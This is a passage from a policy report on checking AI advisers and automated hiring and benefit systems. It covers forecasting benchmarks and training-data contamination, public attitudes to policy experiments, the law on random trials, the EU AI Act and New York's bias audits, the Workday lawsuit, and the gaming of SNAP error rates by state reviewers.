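A model trained on a trial's results can repeat them and appear to be forecasting. GPT-4o estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, which matched the published estimate rather than the 4.7 in the benchmark sample. Batistoni and colleagues can't tell whether the paper was in its training data. But a model can't always recall what it was trained on. OLMo 2 failed to reproduce the Swedish trial's results, even though the trial is in its public training data.

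Vivalt used only papers first released after each model's training data ended, and searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports. The models had no internet access and had to say if they recognized a result. They recognized no results from the papers Vivalt kept, but did recognize some from papers already excluded for earlier disclosure. The models still beat the average-effect rule after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best.

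These forecasts were made after the papers came out, so they still depend on the developers' cut-off dates being right. Sealing a forecast before anyone has analysed the data is safer. Epoch AI makes the same point about ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting that uses only questions about events that haven't happened yet. A ministry should also prefer trials that are still collecting data, because early findings often circulate before a paper appears.

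### AI forecasts of events

AI has become about as good as the best people at forecasting ordinary events, such as elections or economic figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a weakness.

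*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more recent contest in which ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

AI forecasting systems may add little to a market that already exists. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench questions for which forecasters were given the current market price. By August 2026, none of the 527 entrants had reliably beaten that price. An AI adviser that has seen a decision market's prices is therefore a poor independent check on them.

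Forecasting an event is also easier than forecasting what a policy would change. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. In November 2026, experts there thought AI still trailed the best people on these questions. The institute is now testing AI on Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Unlike a ministry with a real policy, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see both outcomes.

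### Goals and missing options

All these methods check predictions, which are only part of policy advice.

| Part of the advice | Decision market | Phased rollout | Sealed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What this policy will do | A second forecast, if the contracts are designed to measure an effect | A measurement, after months or years | No direct check |
| How well the adviser forecasts in general | One policy at a time | One policy at a time | Yes, over many trials |
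| How much each goal should count | No | No | No |
| Options nobody proposed | No | No | No |

Suppose the adviser correctly predicts that a wage subsidy will put more people in work than training will, but that training will lead to better-paid jobs. If it recommends the subsidy, it has put employment ahead of pay. Payroll records can't show that this priority was a mistake, because it is a judgment about what the ministry should want.

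Choosing what to measure involves the same kind of judgment. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes markets for choosing research projects. The organizers found no single good measure of research, so they averaged forecasts of several outcomes. Traders could estimate how likely each outcome was, but their estimates didn't settle whether the outcomes deserved equal weight. An AI adviser can choose and weight outcomes without saying so. The ministry can ask it to list predicted effects on employment, pay and cost separately, so that ministers decide how much weight each gets.

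Options that the adviser leaves out are harder to notice. If many of the long-term unemployed can't work because they have no childcare, paying for childcare may be the best policy. An adviser that compares only training and subsidies could forecast the results of both perfectly and still miss this better option. Nobody would then open a market on childcare or try it in any district. Officials could write their own list of options before they see the adviser's, and ask jobseekers and caseworkers to add to it.

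## Permission, incentives and whether anyone acts on the results

A ministry that introduces a policy in random order, or an employer that interviews applicants its software rejected, has to persuade people to accept a lottery. Psychologists disagree about how hard that is.

### Do people object to experiments?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, people read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow safety rules that prevent deadly infections. One group read that the director prints the rules on doctors' badges, another that the director puts them on posters, and others that the director randomly assigns patients to badge or poster. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badge scored 3.93, the poster 4.35 and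 the experiment 2.74.

The pattern recurred in most of the other settings they tried. The last column of this table is the share who object to policy A plus the share who object to policy B.

| Subject | Object to policy A | Object to policy B | Object to testing A against B | A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 34.7% |
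| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 39.9% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 39.5% |

That sum matters because of an objection in *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019). If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to a lottery between a dairy dessert and a peanut one, even if none of them dislikes lotteries. Each participant in these studies had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how people would have rated their less-preferred policy. Across seven scenarios, the estimated rating averaged 3.44, and the rating of the experiments averaged 3.48.

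Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. About 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert example can't explain. But while 44% of participants rated the experiment the worst of the three options, 37% rated it the best.

People's reasons were not very consistent. In the four experiments that Meyer and colleagues analysed for reasons, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although nobody had consented to the policy either. Randomness itself bothered few people. The aversion to testing was about 30% weaker, but still present, in a scenario where patients at a walk-in clinic already got one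 drug or another depending on which doctor was free. Health professionals reacted much as the public did.

Later replications did not settle whether people are averse to experiments. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis, who concluded that there is no general aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the one exact replication did find the aversion, and that the other six studies changed so many details at once that nobody can tell which change altered the result.

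Surveys about public policy find more support for experiments. In *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, Dur, Non and colleagues (2024) asked 2,114 Dutch voters about six policies, telling them that the effects were uncertain. A majority approved of an experiment for five of the six policies, and for four of the six, the experiment was more popular than either adopting the policy or doing nothing. *The E-Word* (2023), a German survey of over 1,900 people, found that 75% supported testing policies on a small scale first, and that calling the test an "experiment" made no difference.

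The Dutch respondents knew that nobody was sure what worked, while Meyer's participants read about a director who simply chose a policy. This difference may explain part of the gap, and suggests that a ministry should admit its uncertainty before announcing a lottery. None of these studies covered random benefit inspections, which are probably harder to accept than a random choice between a badge and a poster.

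Politicians may be more cautious about policy experiments than they need to be. Dur and colleagues surveyed 126 Dutch politicians and told a random half of them the voters' views before asking for their own. Of those told, the politicians who had underestimated public support became more favourable to experiments. The sample leaned left, so other politicians might respond differently. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian agencies found it easier to launch uncertain programmes at full scale than to phase them in so that researchers could test them, partly because politicians wanted to show they could act.

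### Unequal treatment, or an experiment on everyone

The main ethical objection to a lottery is that it treats people in the same position differently. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* argues that it is hard to justify giving money to only one of two equally poor households. In trials in Kenya and South Africa, some people in the control groups thought the division was unfair. A related objection is that a test uses people as a means. If an agency inspects a claimant only to improve its statistics, she gives up her time for other people's benefit.

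The usual reply is that deploying an untested system is also an experiment on people, but nobody learns from it. Meyer and colleagues write that the world outside a trial is often "the A condition of an A/B test that was never conducted". The Dutch student-finance agency applied its risk score to 350,000 students without asking them, and for most of the time it used the score, it didn't know whether two of the three criteria worked. Meyer adds in Nautilus that without trials, decisions depend on the intuitions of whoever happens to run the company or hospital.

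This reply is convincing when nobody knows which option is better, but not when there is already good evidence that one is worse. It is stronger when some people have to wait anyway, as in a phased rollout. It is incomplete for random inspections, because most of the people inspected would otherwise not be inspected. Jury service is a closer comparison, since it also burdens people chosen at random for the public's benefit. Courts usually pay jurors something, and a benefit agency could pay inspected claimants whose claims turn out to be correct.

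### When the law permits a lottery

Discrimination law seldom prevents a lottery that gives everyone the same chance, whatever their sex, age or origin. The legal risk arises when an analyst gives one group a higher chance, for example to get enough Black applicants to measure a model's errors about them. In US hiring, choosing interviewees by race exposes the employer to a claim of disparate treatment. The employer can avoid this by raising everyone's chance equally.

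Public authorities must also generally treat like cases alike unless they have an objective reason not to. Learning from a test can be such a reason if the test has a defined purpose and an end date. France amended its constitution in 2003 to allow experimental laws on those terms. Finland passed a special act for its basic-income trial of 2017 and 2018, in which 2,000 unemployed people chosen by lottery received €560 a month without conditions. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), a US appeals court allowed New York to try out work requirements for welfare recipients in only some districts.

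The EU's data-protection regulation requires an organization to have a lawful basis for using people's data and to tell them how it uses the data. The organization may reuse existing records for statistics, such as comparing stored risk scores with later payroll records, if it doesn't use the results in decisions about particular people. A welfare agency that inspects cases at random doesn't meet this condition, because its inspectors will reclaim any wrong payments they find. The agency therefore also needs a legal power to investigate people it doesn't suspect.

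People picked at random for inspection have to produce documents or let an official into their homes, whereas people who lose a lottery for a training place are no worse off than before. European human-rights law protects the home and private life, so an inspection that intrudes on them must have a legal basis and be proportionate. US law can be less protective. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed New York to end a mother's welfare payments because she refused a caseworker's home visit. An agency can make random checks easier to defend by starting with records it already has, visiting only when these don't settle the question, and continuing payments in the meantime.

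Even a lawful check can lose political support. The US Internal Revenue Service used to audit a random sample of tax returns line by line every few years. In 1995 it cancelled the next round after complaints about the cost and the burden on taxpayers. As a result, it has no such sample of individual returns for the tax years between 1988 and 2001.

### Who pays for knowledge that everyone can use?

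By the cost formula for holdouts, an employer that hires 500 people a year and holds out a tenth of them would spend about \$520,000 over 17 years to detect a 4-point effect on early departures. Suppose a hundred such employers use the same model, and each values the answer at \$20,000. None would pay for the test alone, although the answer is worth \$2 million to them together. If they pooled their hires, they would have enough for the test in about nine weeks, plus a year's wait to see who leaves, and each would pay around \$5,200.

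But each employer would do better still by letting the other 99 run the test, because it would learn the answer anyway. Competitors might also use whatever an employer learns from the test, for instance that people with career breaks do well. Rejected applicants could use a bad result in court. Some employers may therefore lose more than they gain by running a holdout, even if its value to the public is large.

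| Remedy | Why employers would take part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled holdout run by the vendor | The vendor makes it a condition of the contract | The vendor has a reason to bury a bad result |
| Sample drawn by a regulator | The law requires it | The regulator needs staff, and penalties encourage cheating |
| Public funding | Somebody else pays | Employers with the most to hide won't apply |

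The vendor's version takes the least extra work because the vendor already scores every application. But the vendor needs its clients' cooperation, since they hold the records of who was a good hire. It could also lose clients to rivals that don't require a holdout. A regulator can remove that disadvantage by requiring holdouts from every large vendor.

Public funding suits questions that no single vendor would ask, such as whether several vendors' models reject the same good applicants. It needn't be expensive, since the 17,500 interviews in the earlier example of a draw from rejected applications would cost just over \$1 million. The best arrangement is probably for vendors to run the holdout, an outside body to select the applicants at random and publish the results, and public money to cover the extra interviews.

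### What the EU and New York require

The EU's AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants or help authorities decide on benefits as high-risk. Providers will have to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Organizations that use these systems will also have to monitor them and keep their automatic logs for at least six months.

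These duties do not yet apply because the EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the postponement did not change the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the rules for high-risk systems excessive and complains that the EU only delayed them.

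Even once they take effect, the monitoring rules won't require a holdout. A provider could probably comply by analysing only the people its clients hired, leaving out everyone the system rejected. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short to study which hires leave within a year, so an employer that wants to learn from outcomes has to keep its logs longer.

New York City has had a narrower law since 2023. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity. It doesn't cover age or disability, or measure whether the people selected do well. Penalties run up to \$1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

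In December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's auditors made to the city's hotline didn't reach the right office. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this law because rejected applicants usually can't tell that software rejected them or that the audit is missing.

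### What the Workday lawsuit has brought into the open

A court can order companies to produce records they would never publish, but this has only partly worked in the age, race, sex and disability discrimination case against Workday.

On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had chosen the test data and used the results to give legal advice, so the tests were confidential. The judge also refused access to applicants' records held by Workday's customers, because Workday had no legal right to obtain them on demand. The applicants had asked customers directly, and some had told them to ask Workday.

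Workday uses its own tools, and the applicants did win access to reports it had prepared on the make-up of its workforce. Such reports are only a rough guide, since they describe the people a company employs and not those its software rejected. According to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, the court had also told the two sides to agree on when Workday would produce a list of customers that had switched on certain AI features. In July 2026 the court confirmed that the applicant data were unavailable, because Workday keeps them in separate customer accounts that its contracts bar it from freely opening. A vendor with similar contracts would have to change them before it could run a pooled holdout.

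More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday also argued that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained so far don't include it. Workday further argued that the applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that didn't.

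That comparison is much weaker than a holdout, though it sounds like one. People join such a case because employers turned them down, so their accounts would look alike even if the software had raised the rejection rate from 90% to 95%. A useful comparison would have to cover every applicant at both sets of employers, including those who got the job. The court will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

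The ruling on bias tests also gives companies a reason to keep such tests private. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm, advise companies to run them under lawyers' direction. That is sensible for a company facing a lawsuit, but other employers that use the tool learn nothing from the tests. Connecticut, by contrast, has given employers more reason to test a tool before they rely on it. Mills reports that since October 2026, employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

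### Results that nobody wants

Publishing a result doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, as the delays of seven years in Sweden and ten in the Netherlands showed. The Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* argues that a trial creates organized groups with a stake in the policy, and that each group then publicizes the evidence that suits it. This is a reason to decide before the trial what result would end the policy.

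Disappointing results may also discourage officials from testing. Briscese and List (2026), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, plan a survey experiment in which policymakers learn a trial's findings. Some will also learn how reliable the trial's methods were, to separate a dislike of evaluation in general from doubts about that one trial.

Tying money to the result is one way to make an agency take it seriously, but this can go wrong, as it did in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme.

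### Food assistance: a random check with penalties

Every month, each state draws a random sample of its SNAP cases and checks whether each household received the right amount. Federal reviewers recheck some of these cases. The error rate is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of all benefits, leaving out small errors. Most errors are honest mistakes by households or caseworkers, so the rate does not measure fraud.

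For years, states with persistently high error rates faced penalties, and until 2018 the best performers could earn bonuses. State employees did the first review, so the people measuring the error rates worked for the government that would gain or lose money from them.

Several states took a consultant's advice on lowering their error rates. In a 2017 settlement with the Justice Department, Wisconsin admitted that its reviewers had asked households leading questions. The reviewers had also given cases with errors extra scrutiny to try to overturn the errors, and had discouraged some households from cooperating so that the reviewers could drop those cases. Wisconsin paid about \$7 million and Virginia slightly more. Florida later paid \$17.5 million and Texas \$15.3 million.

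Dropping a few cases can change the measured error rate a lot. Suppose a state randomly samples 1,000 equal payments, of which 80 should not have been made at all, so the true error rate is 8%. If reviewers drop 30 of the 80 as "incomplete", the remaining sample is no longer random, and its error rate falls to 50 out of 970, or 5.2%.

The problem was so widespread that the federal government published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. The rate was 3.7% in 2014 and 6.3% in 2017, after reviewers had tightened the process. Some of that rise may reflect more mistakes, but the earlier figures were too unreliable to show how much.

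States now have much more money at stake. The federal government has traditionally paid the full cost of benefits, but under a July 2025 budget law, states will start paying a share in October 2027, based on their error rates.

| State's error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

A state that distributes \$3 billion a year in benefits and has an error rate of 8% would owe \$300 million. If its reviewers dropped the 30 cases in the example, it would owe nothing. Past settlements were small by comparison.

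Honest measurement can also put a state in the wrong bracket. If the true rate is 9% and the margin of error is 1.8 points, the measured rate has more than a one in four chance of falling below 8% or reaching 10%. Either result changes the state's bill by \$150 million. The law postpones the charge by up to two years for states with rates above about 13.3%, so a state just under that level could save money by making more mistakes.

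States can lower their payment error rates by training caseworkers and fixing their software, which the law is meant to encourage. They can also demand more documents from every household, which prevents some wrong payments but also drives away people who are entitled to help. The payment error rate doesn't count people who wrongly receive nothing.

A regulator that drew random samples of hiring or benefit decisions could avoid some of this by using reviewers who don't work for the organization under review and by raising charges gradually instead of in steps. It could also publish the range of error rates that are possible given the dropped cases. In the example, the error rate would be 5% if all 30 dropped cases were correct and 8% if all were wrong. Publishing that range would leave the state little to gain from dropping them.
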